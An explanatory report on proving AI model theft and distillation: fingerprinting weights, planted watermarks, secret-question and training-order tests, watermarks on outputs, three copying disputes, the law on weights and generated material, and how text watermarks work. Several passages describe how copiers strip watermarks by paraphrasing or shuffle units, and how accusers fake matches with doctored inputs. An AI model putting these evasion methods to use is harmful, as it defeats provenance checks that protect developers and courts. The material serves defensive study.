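The test works because each layer of a model has thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If someone shuffles the units and their connections together, the model still gives the same answers. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In a copy, the first unit should pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. In an unrelated model, the order of the pairs should be random. With just ten units, the chance of a perfect match is

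1 ÷ 10! = 1 ÷ 3,628,800.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found them all. One of the models was Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed Mistral's statement that its leaked "miqu" model came from Llama 2.

A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first lines up units that respond alike. It does not give exact p-values, but it detected related models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

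In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) usually need only each model's embedding table, which represents each token as a list of numbers. They find the rearrangement that best lines up the two tables and calculate how likely such a good fit would be by chance. Their method classified every case correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for such tests, while four earlier methods classified 81.2% to 99.6% of cases correctly.

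A thief who tried to hide a model's origin by adding noise to its embeddings would ruin the model first. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, noise as large as the original numbers cut the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54.1% to 26.0%, about what guessing would achieve, but the embedding tables still matched almost perfectly.

Weight comparisons can also work after a model has been compressed or merged with others. *SELF* (2025) describes a method that recognised versions of Llama 2 after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The method also linked EvoLLM-jp-7B to the models whose weights it combines.

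Training two models on the same data does not cause a false match in these tests. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Two models matched if they shared a starting point and not otherwise, whichever dataset each was trained on. This leaves one innocent explanation for a match, which is that two developers who used the same architecture, software and random seed could start from identical numbers.

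Some of Zhang and Goldstein's p-values are below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In practice, a p-value that small is no more convincing than one in a trillion, because the chance that somebody tested the wrong file is far higher than either. Their method does not show which of two related models came first, or whether both came from a third model.

### Marks planted in the weights

All copies of a model share the same natural fingerprint, so it cannot show which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark for identifying the leaked copy, a 128-bit message that records the time and the data centre or server where the copy was running. Their software adds error-correcting bits and spreads the message across randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each weight slightly. It chooses changes that further training is unlikely to disturb. Calculating the watermark takes a tenth of a second.

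Brown and colleagues trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still recover the whole message, with fewer than 3% of the raw bits wrong. This was a mild test, since Llemma's extra training was more than 600,000 times as long. The experiment did not test deliberate removal or the extreme compression that the thief in their scenario would use to get the weights out. That compression could erase the watermark's small changes to the weights.

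### Secret questions and training order

An investigator needs the suspect model's weights for all these tests, but many companies offer only an API. A developer can prepare for this by training its own model to give unusual answers to secret questions. If the suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured one version of this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The owner taught the model wrong labels for 100 unusual pictures. Unrelated models gave the same wrong labels at most 10% of the time, while copies that had been trained further did so at least 48% of the time. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching on each picture, the chance that it matches on 48 or more is below 1 in 10²⁰.

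The questions have to stay secret. Once an owner reveals them in a dispute, the next thief can train a copied model to answer them normally.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a suspect model without planting anything in the original beforehand. Language models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The investigator measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the owner's training examples, then checks whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in the owner's training. If the owner shuffled the data, an independent model should show no such trend, whatever text it was trained on.

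Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose). The p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. The test requires the owner to show an expert the training data and its order, which a company that guards its data may not want to do.

Another version of the test needs only a few hundred tokens of the suspect model's output, but the owner must repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so repeating even the last 1% could cost about $780,000 each time.

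Counting how often two models give the same answer takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses unrelated models as controls, and the suspect model's answers must match the original's significantly more often than the controls' answers do. But if the controls were trained on very different data, an independently trained model may still look like a copy.

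### Traces of watermarked answers

To detect distillation, a developer can watermark the answers it sells. A student model trained on enough of them may pick up the watermark's bias towards certain words. The developer then asks the student many questions and uses a secret key to check its answers for that bias.

In their October 2026 comparison, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers marked by each of three systems, GINSEW, ADFP and Radioactivity. GINSEW left its clearest signal in a student trained through follow-up questions. ADFP often left no signal, and Radioactivity sometimes scored students trained on marked answers lower than those trained on unmarked ones.

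A copier can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Translating them into French and back weakened Radioactivity's signal, but lowered the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Paraphrasing also weakened the signal and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, though it made the student's writing much less like the teacher's. Someone who wanted the teacher's abilities and did not care about its style would probably accept that. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes other ways to remove an inherited watermark and reports that watermarks from several teachers can interfere with each other.

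Other researchers have designed watermarks for reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) presents one that its creators could detect reliably, with "essentially no false alarms". Lv, Zhou and colleagues presented another, ReasMark, in July 2026. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not test either watermark, so the poor results for the other three may not apply to these two.

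Real copying campaigns collect millions of answers, which may leave a stronger trace than 1,000 did. But a trace can have an innocent cause, because customers post answers online and other developers scrape them. A trace of a watermark in reasoning that the company never shows customers would be harder to explain this way.

### How an accuser can fake a match

Most research on these tests assumes that the accuser is honest and the suspect may be lying. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite case. Their dishonest accuser makes tiny changes to pictures so that many different models mislabel them, without teaching any model secret answers. The accuser registers these pictures as the secret test and later presents a rival model's expected wrong answers as evidence of copying.

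In one experiment, an unrelated model with a different architecture and different training pictures gave the expected answer for 94.3% of the doctored pictures, far above the 48% that identified real copies. The accuser needed about three hours to train ten helper models and 14 minutes to doctor the pictures. The trick also worked on Amazon's Rekognition service, which gave the expected answer 68.4% of the time, above the test's strictest threshold of 59%.

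A registration date does not prevent this fraud, because the accuser can prepare the pictures before the rival's model exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge could choose the secret questions, or try the accuser's questions on several models known to be independent. If those models also appear to be copies, the judge should reject the claim. Training new large language models for this would be far too expensive, but a court could use existing ones from other developers.

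*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against three fingerprinting methods. A comparison of weights is harder to fake, but an accuser could copy a suspect's published weights, alter them slightly and present them as earlier work. Dated training records would help expose this.

### Three disputes

In 2024, Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. It could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient texts.

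The Tsinghua team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and never published the data, so the slips worked like secret questions, though nobody had planned them that way. Similar answers about well-known texts would have proved little. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Tsinghua's Liu Zhiyuan said that Llama3-V even made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua model. Two of the Stanford students apologised, and their team withdrew Llama3-V.

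The evidence against Huawei in July 2025 was weaker. A group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer and compared the two models' patterns across layers. Zhang (2025) reports that the correlation between the two models was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Huawei said it had developed and trained Pangu independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

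Whether a correlation of 0.927 indicates copying depends on how strongly unrelated models correlate. If the weights in most models vary more in later layers than in early ones, two unrelated models could easily have a high correlation. Still, the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. They also examined 25 other models, including Pangu, and described Pangu's origin as unclear. Huawei and Alibaba have both published their models' weights, so other researchers can run stronger tests.

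In January 2026, a similar accusation in South Korea collapsed within days. Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a start-up, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in some of the LayerNorm parameters, which adjust the size of signals inside a model.

These parameters are a poor fingerprint because developers usually start them all at 1, and they often stay close together. Suppose one model has the values 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two lists are, is

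(0.90 + 1.10 + 0.99) ÷ 3.02 ≈ 0.99, or 99%,

even though no value is the same in both places.

Upstage held a public session the next day and presented training logs and checkpoints from different stages. Newsspace (2026) reports that these records showed the company had trained the model from a random start, and that the accuser apologised. Upstage had a lot to lose because it was one of five teams in a government-funded project, and Digital Today reports that one team was due to be eliminated after results that month. A developer that keeps its checkpoints can answer a false accusation much faster than one that has to rely on statistical arguments.

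### A copied file or a distilled model?

No single test covers both kinds of copying:

| Test | What the investigator needs | Can it detect copied weights? | Can it detect distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural fingerprint in the weights | Both models' weights | Yes, even after long further training | No |
| Planted mark in the weights | The suspect's weights and the owner's key | Yes, after light further training | No |
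| Secret questions | The suspect's answers | Yes | Only if the copier collected the secret answers |
| Training order | The suspect's token probabilities and the owner's ordered training data | Yes, in most cases tested | Possibly; the main experiments used fine-tuned copies |
| Watermarked answers | The suspect's answers and the owner's key | Usually not, if separate software adds the watermark | Sometimes |

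An investigator can combine weight comparison with watermark detection. If the suspect model's weights match the owner's, it was probably built from a copied file. If the weights do not match but the suspect model shows the owner's watermark, distillation is more likely.

A weight comparison would probably be the most persuasive test in court. The method can be public, another expert can repeat it, and the chance of a false match is known if the test's assumptions hold. An accuser usually cannot get the weights of a rival's closed model, but a court could order the rival to show them to an independent expert. Results from secret questions or a training-order test might justify such a court order.

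A match would still not prove theft, because many developers allow others to build on their models. Meta's terms for Llama 3, for example, allow this but require products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". The accuser would also have to show that the suspect had no permission or broke the licence.

Distillation is harder to prove. A watermark trace might support a case, but results so far are too inconsistent for the trace to be enough on its own, and a court would also want account records, payment details and saved queries. Outsiders cannot run any of these tests if a thief never lets them use the stolen model or see its output.

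## Court cases and laws on who owns models and their output

A developer that can prove copying still needs a law that forbids it. US trade-secret law protects weights fairly well while the developer keeps them secret. Whether any law protects a model against distillation is unsettled, and text or pictures that a model generates with little human input usually have no owner. In outline, the US position is:

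| Type of law | Weights | Distilled copies | Generated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Protected while secret | Unsettled; a stronger case if the copier lied to get access | Not once published or sold; perhaps for hidden reasoning |
| Copyright | Probably no protection | Probably no protection | Only for what a human contributed |
| Contract | Binds people who accepted the terms | Binds the account holder, if a court enforces the term | Does not bind people who get the material second-hand |
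| Computer misuse | Covers break-ins | May cover copiers who return after a ban | Does not apply |

In Beck Reed Riden's May 2026 analysis, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler noted that no published decision had dealt directly with distillation. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases about software, databases and websites.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

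US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The information doesn't need a human author, so a computer-generated file of numbers can qualify. Tishler thinks frontier weights and the methods for training them easily qualify.

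Trade secret protection ends when the secret becomes public. After LLaMA's weights spread online in 2023, Meta might still have been able to sue whoever leaked them, but it could hardly have claimed that they were secret.

Reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it is made, is lawful. In 1974 the US Supreme Court treated it as a fair way to learn a trade secret, and Congress later wrote the exception into the Defend Trade Secrets Act, as *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* explains. Patents can offer protection even against reverse engineering, but an inventor must publish the invention to get one. In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan doubts that patents would help much here, because they seldom survive the courts' tests for abstract ideas and adequate explanation.

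Distillation looks like reverse engineering, since a customer buys a model's answers and studies them. The best precedent for the argument that distillation is improper is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 case in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine might still be improper. The bot's daily rate was about seven times the average that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign in 2026, and nobody could have matched either rate by hand.

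Each insurance quote came from Compulife's secret database, so enough quotes amounted to a copy of part of it. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. However, a model's answers are not pieces of its weights, so a developer would have to argue that the secret is the model's learned ability as a whole. That ability is hard to define, and the developer sells access to it to almost anyone.

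The developer has a stronger case if the copier lied, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false names is therefore in a weaker position than an ordinary customer who studied the answers. Hidden reasoning traces are also easier to defend as secrets than final answers, because the developer withholds them and copiers had to trick the model into outputting them.

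A company accused of distilling another developer's model may say that it used the model's answers only to check its own. Elon Musk gave a version of this explanation in court in 2026, after admitting that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Tishler points out that checking and distilling can look alike from outside, because both involve many structured queries and saved answers. The developer would probably need the accused company's internal records to tell them apart.

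### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case about AI secrets concerned chips and data centres, not model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

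Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable care to protect them. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had already published some of the information in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, and in June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of the thefts or order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he had meant to benefit himself and his company,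 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

One jury's verdict suggests that "reasonable" secrecy is a much lower standard than good security, though it does not bind other courts. RAND's benchmark for SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, allows only 20 people to copy a model's weights. A developer could fall far short of this benchmark and still win a trade-secret case after a theft.

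In August Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts, finding no sign that his colleagues in China worked for the government or that he had intended to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The prosecution had relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. Many founders flatter a government to get its money, so such an application is weak evidence of a plan to hand over secrets.

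Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in total, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to use stolen documents to found a valuable company.

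### xAI's suits over departing staff

A company that believes a departing employee took trade secrets to a rival can sue the employee, the rival or both. xAI sued both Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, and OpenAI after Li quit in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares three days before leaving and later admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok model. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says Li never worked there.

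Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate case against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had described misconduct by former employees but none by OpenAI. xAI then amended its complaint to focus on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June and did not let xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

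Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, so asking Li about it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI wanted Li to reveal anything confidential. xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

This rule makes sense for the job market, because otherwise hardly anyone could change employers without putting the new one at risk. But it leaves developers with little protection for what their engineers know. The government could prosecute Ding because he had copied files, which left a trail. An engineer who describes a training method from memory in an interview leaves almost no evidence, and the listener can usually say it sounded like ordinary experience.

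### Whether weights have an author

If copyright covered a model's weights, it would protect them even after publication, unlike trade-secret law. But copyright protects only original expression by a human author, and weights may contain none. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright probably does not cover weights.

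Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. They add that US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that weights are mainly instructions for a calculation.

The developers' strongest comparison is with ordinary software. In the 1980s a US appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a machine translates object code from a program that a human wrote, whereas weights aren't translated from a human-written program. Copyright probably does cover the code that loads and runs a model, but a thief can replace that code with other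 software.

A developer might instead argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and taking everything available on the web is not creative selection. The European Union has a separate right for databases that requires investment instead of creativity. Its top court ruled in 2004 that money spent creating data does not count towards that investment, so the right is hard to apply to weights that the developer created by training.

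Henderson and Lemley also consider an alternative in which a developer makes its model memorise text that the developer owns, then claims that the weights contain a copy of that text. They doubt that any company would try it, because authors and artists make the same argument against AI companies. European courts have divided on a similar point. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) contrasts a 2025 English ruling that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs with a German ruling that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics. On the German view, weights can contain material that belongs to other people even if the developer has no copyright in the weights.

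This uncertainty affects published models as well as stolen ones. A licence for an open-weight model usually permits copying on certain conditions. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs that permission, and someone who got the file from a third party may be able to ignore the conditions. Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA also relied on copyright law, and Henderson and Lemley report that people began to contest them.

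Unfair competition law has also protected model weights in China. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company had competed unfairly with Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning selfies into cartoons. This kind of claim doesn't require the model to have an author. But the case concerned copied parameters, so the ruling may not help a developer whose model someone has distilled.

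### Who owns what a model generates

The leading US case on AI-generated material began in 2018, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025 that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

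*Thaler v. Perlmutter* did not settle how much a person must contribute to own the copyright in an AI-generated picture, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human created the picture. Most people who use an image generator write prompts, reject bad results and try again. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person sufficient control over the result, even if the person revises them many times. A person can still own the copyright in their own text or drawings that remain visible in the output, a creative arrangement of generated pieces, or substantial changes made afterwards.

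The day after that report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that its maker created by selecting and combining many AI-generated fragments. The copyright covers that selection and arrangement, so it does not stop someone else from using one of the fragments.

Chinese courts have been more willing to find a human author, though not in every case. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned a picture of a young woman he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgment. It ordered a blogger who used the picture without permission to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70). In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, and the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by someone who could not produce records of how they had made an image. Keeping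 prompts and drafts would therefore help anyone who hopes to enforce such a right in China.

Britain is unusual in having a rule for works with no human author. Its 1988 copyright act gives the rights for 50 years to whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work, which might be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule. The EU has no equivalent, and its courts require a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. In 2023 a Prague court refused to protect an image that a user had generated from a prompt.

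In most of these places, a company that generates an advertisement from one prompt may have no copyright claim if a competitor copies it. Someone who distils a model also benefits, because the millions of answers they save usually have no author. Even if the answers were copyrighted, the distiller might own the copyright. Henderson and Lemley quote terms in which OpenAI assigns the user whatever rights it has in an answer, and Anthropic does the same for users who comply with its terms.

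People do not own copyright in their own faces, so victims of fake images must usually rely on privacy, harassment or removal laws unless the fake was made from a photograph they took.

### Terms that forbid building a rival

AI companies have generally relied on contracts instead of copyright to object to distillation, as *Distilling the arguments down* observes. Under OpenAI's terms, users may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Most US courts hold customers to terms that a website displayed clearly, and people usually have to accept the terms to open an account.

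Henderson and Lemley nevertheless think courts might not enforce such a ban. As of 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had sued a user to enforce its terms of use. The main legal obstacle is pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress decided what copyright covers, but state law governs contracts. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that merely recreates a right to stop copying that Congress chose not to grant.

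US appeals courts disagree about when that happens:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a database, although copyright alone would not have protected the data. It held that a contract between two parties differs from a right against the whole world.
- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms forbade copying. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court saw its contract claim as an attempt to control copying anyway.

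Henderson and Lemley consider the lyrics case almost identical to distillation, in which a developer tries to control answers it does not own. A California judge went further in 2024 and dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts. The judge thought X was trying to create a private copyright system by imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of users.

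That reasoning fits distillation less well than Henderson and Lemley suggest. The company in the X case collected information that anyone could see, while a distiller needs an account and has the model produce new answers at the developer's expense. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* also points out that courts have enforced contracts against reverse engineering, even though trade-secret law permits it. A developer's chances would therefore depend partly on where it sued.

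A judge might also object to terms that ban competition. In 1990 an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program whose licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. An AI company's terms are less extreme, since a customer can avoid them by not using the service. But if every leading developer imposes the same ban, a new company cannot use any leading model's answers to train its own model.

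Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and would not have accepted Anthropic's terms by doing so. Anthropic could sue the vendor or the original account holder, but the defendant may be untraceable or have no money.

Developers have more difficulty enforcing their rights against foreign copiers. A US court can rule against a Chinese company that does not appear in court, but the developer must then find assets to seize. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts decide case by case whether to recognise US ones. Both countries belong to a convention on enforcing arbitration awards, so an arbitration clause might help. The developer would still have to prove which company was behind accounts opened in false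 names.

Developers may also have their own reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley note that these companies train on web pages whose owners forbid it. A developer that won a strong ruling on its own terms of use would help every website that wants to sue it.

### Fake accounts and regional blocks

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It clearly covers someone who breaks into a server and takes a model's weights, but it is less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to search a database had not violated the Act by searching it in exchange for a bribe. An employee who is allowed to open a confidential file probably does not violate the Act by taking the file to a rival, so prosecutors rely on trade-secret law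 for such cases.

Lying on a sign-up form may not be a crime under the act either. In 2009 a federal judge overturned the conviction of a woman who had helped create a fake MySpace profile. The judge ruled that breaking a website's terms could not by itself be a crime under the act, because otherwise millions of people who give a false age or name online would be criminals.

Getting around a ban is more serious. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop using Facebook's site, and blocked its IP addresses. Power switched to new addresses and carried on. In 2016 an appeals court held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act from the moment it received the letter. A Chinese developer that opens new accounts after Anthropic closes the old ones looks a lot like Power, particularly if it routes its traffic through other countries to avoid a regional block. Anthropic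 would have a better case if it had written to the developer by name, because a general block is not addressed to anyone in particular.

Cases involving stolen payment cards or API keys are simpler, because using them is fraud whether or not distillation is legal. Fraud charges would apply to the people who ran the accounts, but might not give the developer any right to stop the use of a model already trained on the answers.

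In an April 2026 memo, the White House said that the computer-misuse and trade-secret acts are inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese report on proposed US legislation. The facts suggest a narrower problem. Existing laws cover many of the methods the accused companies allegedly used, but the people responsible are hard to identify and bring to court.

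### Bills and sanctions in late 2026

The main US proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would publicly list foreign companies that extract US models' abilities and would provide a basis for sanctions. By late July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

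Critics quoted by 何映辰 object that the bill defines improper extraction largely by whether someone broke a company's terms of service. A private company writes those terms and can change them at any time, so it would partly decide who risks federal sanctions. The critics also think the government could put a company on the list on the word of a US competitor. They want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it lists, and they want explicit protection for safety research and open-source work.

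A second, milder bill followed in October. It would have NIST write guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would not punish anyone, but it could help smaller developers that have no team to look for copying.

Hansen also wants the government to put the accused Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of US goods and technology to listed companies. One of the developers, Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, officially for helping China's military. That did not prevent the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in the summer of 2026. Someone can still open an account under a false name, even if a listing makes chips harder to buy.

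On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding under a different law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. They were his company Shanghai Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

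The act covers companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and the government does not have to prove that a foreign state was involved. The government could therefore impose sanctions two months after a judge acquitted Ding of espionage. It would find the act harder to use against distillers, because the act applies only to trade secrets and no court has decided whether distillation takes a trade secret.

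China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions the next day and said Beijing would take "necessary measures", without naming any. It attributed the country's AI progress to research and investment, ABC News reports.

### Whether stronger rights would help

Supporters of stronger rights argue that a leading model costs a great deal to develop and much less to imitate. If rivals can copy each new model within months, its developer has less time to earn the money back and less reason to build the next one. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

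Weak rights have not stopped investment so far, though the worry that they might is reasonable. US companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres, although their lawyers presumably know how uncertain copyright in model weights and outputs is. Being first, having the most computing power and keeping the best engineers give these companies advantages that don't depend on court rulings.

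Critics argue that stronger rights would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Henderson and Lemley object to letting developers rely on fair use to learn from everyone else's work while forbidding others to learn from theirs. Google can afford a legal team to check where every piece of its training data came from, but a new company may not be able to.

Stronger rights could also expose people who copied nothing to legal claims. Tishler gives the example of a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the developer distilled it from a US model. Trade-secret law can apply to someone who had reason to know that a secret was stolen. If Congress created a public list of distillers, a start-up using a listed company's model could no longer easily claim ignorance, even if only the government had seen the evidence for the listing.

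The critics of H.R. 8283 suggest a narrower test that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. This test would cover the thousands of false accounts described in Anthropic's reports, but not a customer who studies answers under their own name. It also would not cover a developer that buys the transcripts from a reseller, unless Congress made it illegal to buy answers obtained by fraud.

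## Watermarks, provenance records and detectors for AI-generated material

Watermarks give the strongest statistical evidence of a text's origin, but only when the model's developer adds them. A determined person can usually remove them. When there is no watermark, investigators can use provenance records and detectors, but records are often lost and detectors wrongly flag some human writing.

### Favouring half the vocabulary

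*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest text watermark to follow. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret rule and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same split. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. Because the split depends on the previous token, the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

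Banning red tokens would damage the text. After "Barack", the next word should nearly always be "Obama", and a ban would rule that out about half the time. If green tokens instead get a modest bonus added to their scores, the model still picks "Obama", because that word's score is far ahead of the others. The watermark therefore affects word choice mainly where several words would do equally well.

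An investigator who knows the rule can check a text without having the model, by repeating the splits and counting the green tokens. Someone who wrote the text without knowing the rule should have picked green about half the time. In 200 tokens, that means 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the investigator finds 130, the score is

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2.

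An unmarked text would score this high about once in 100,000 times.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their watermark detection threshold at z = 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed. When a small language model wrote watermarked continuations of news articles, 98.4% of its 200-token texts exceeded the threshold. In most of the texts that fell short, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating memorised text.

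Three in 100,000 is a very low error rate for one essay, but a platform that checked 100 million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. The calculation also treats each token as a separate coin toss. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

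### Google's SynthID-Text

Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes as a tournament between tokens. The software uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random bits. It then draws several candidates using the model's normal probabilities, eight for a three-round tournament, and pairs them off. In each pair, a token whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and the software breaks ties at random. The winners meet in a second round that uses their second bits, and so on until one token is left.

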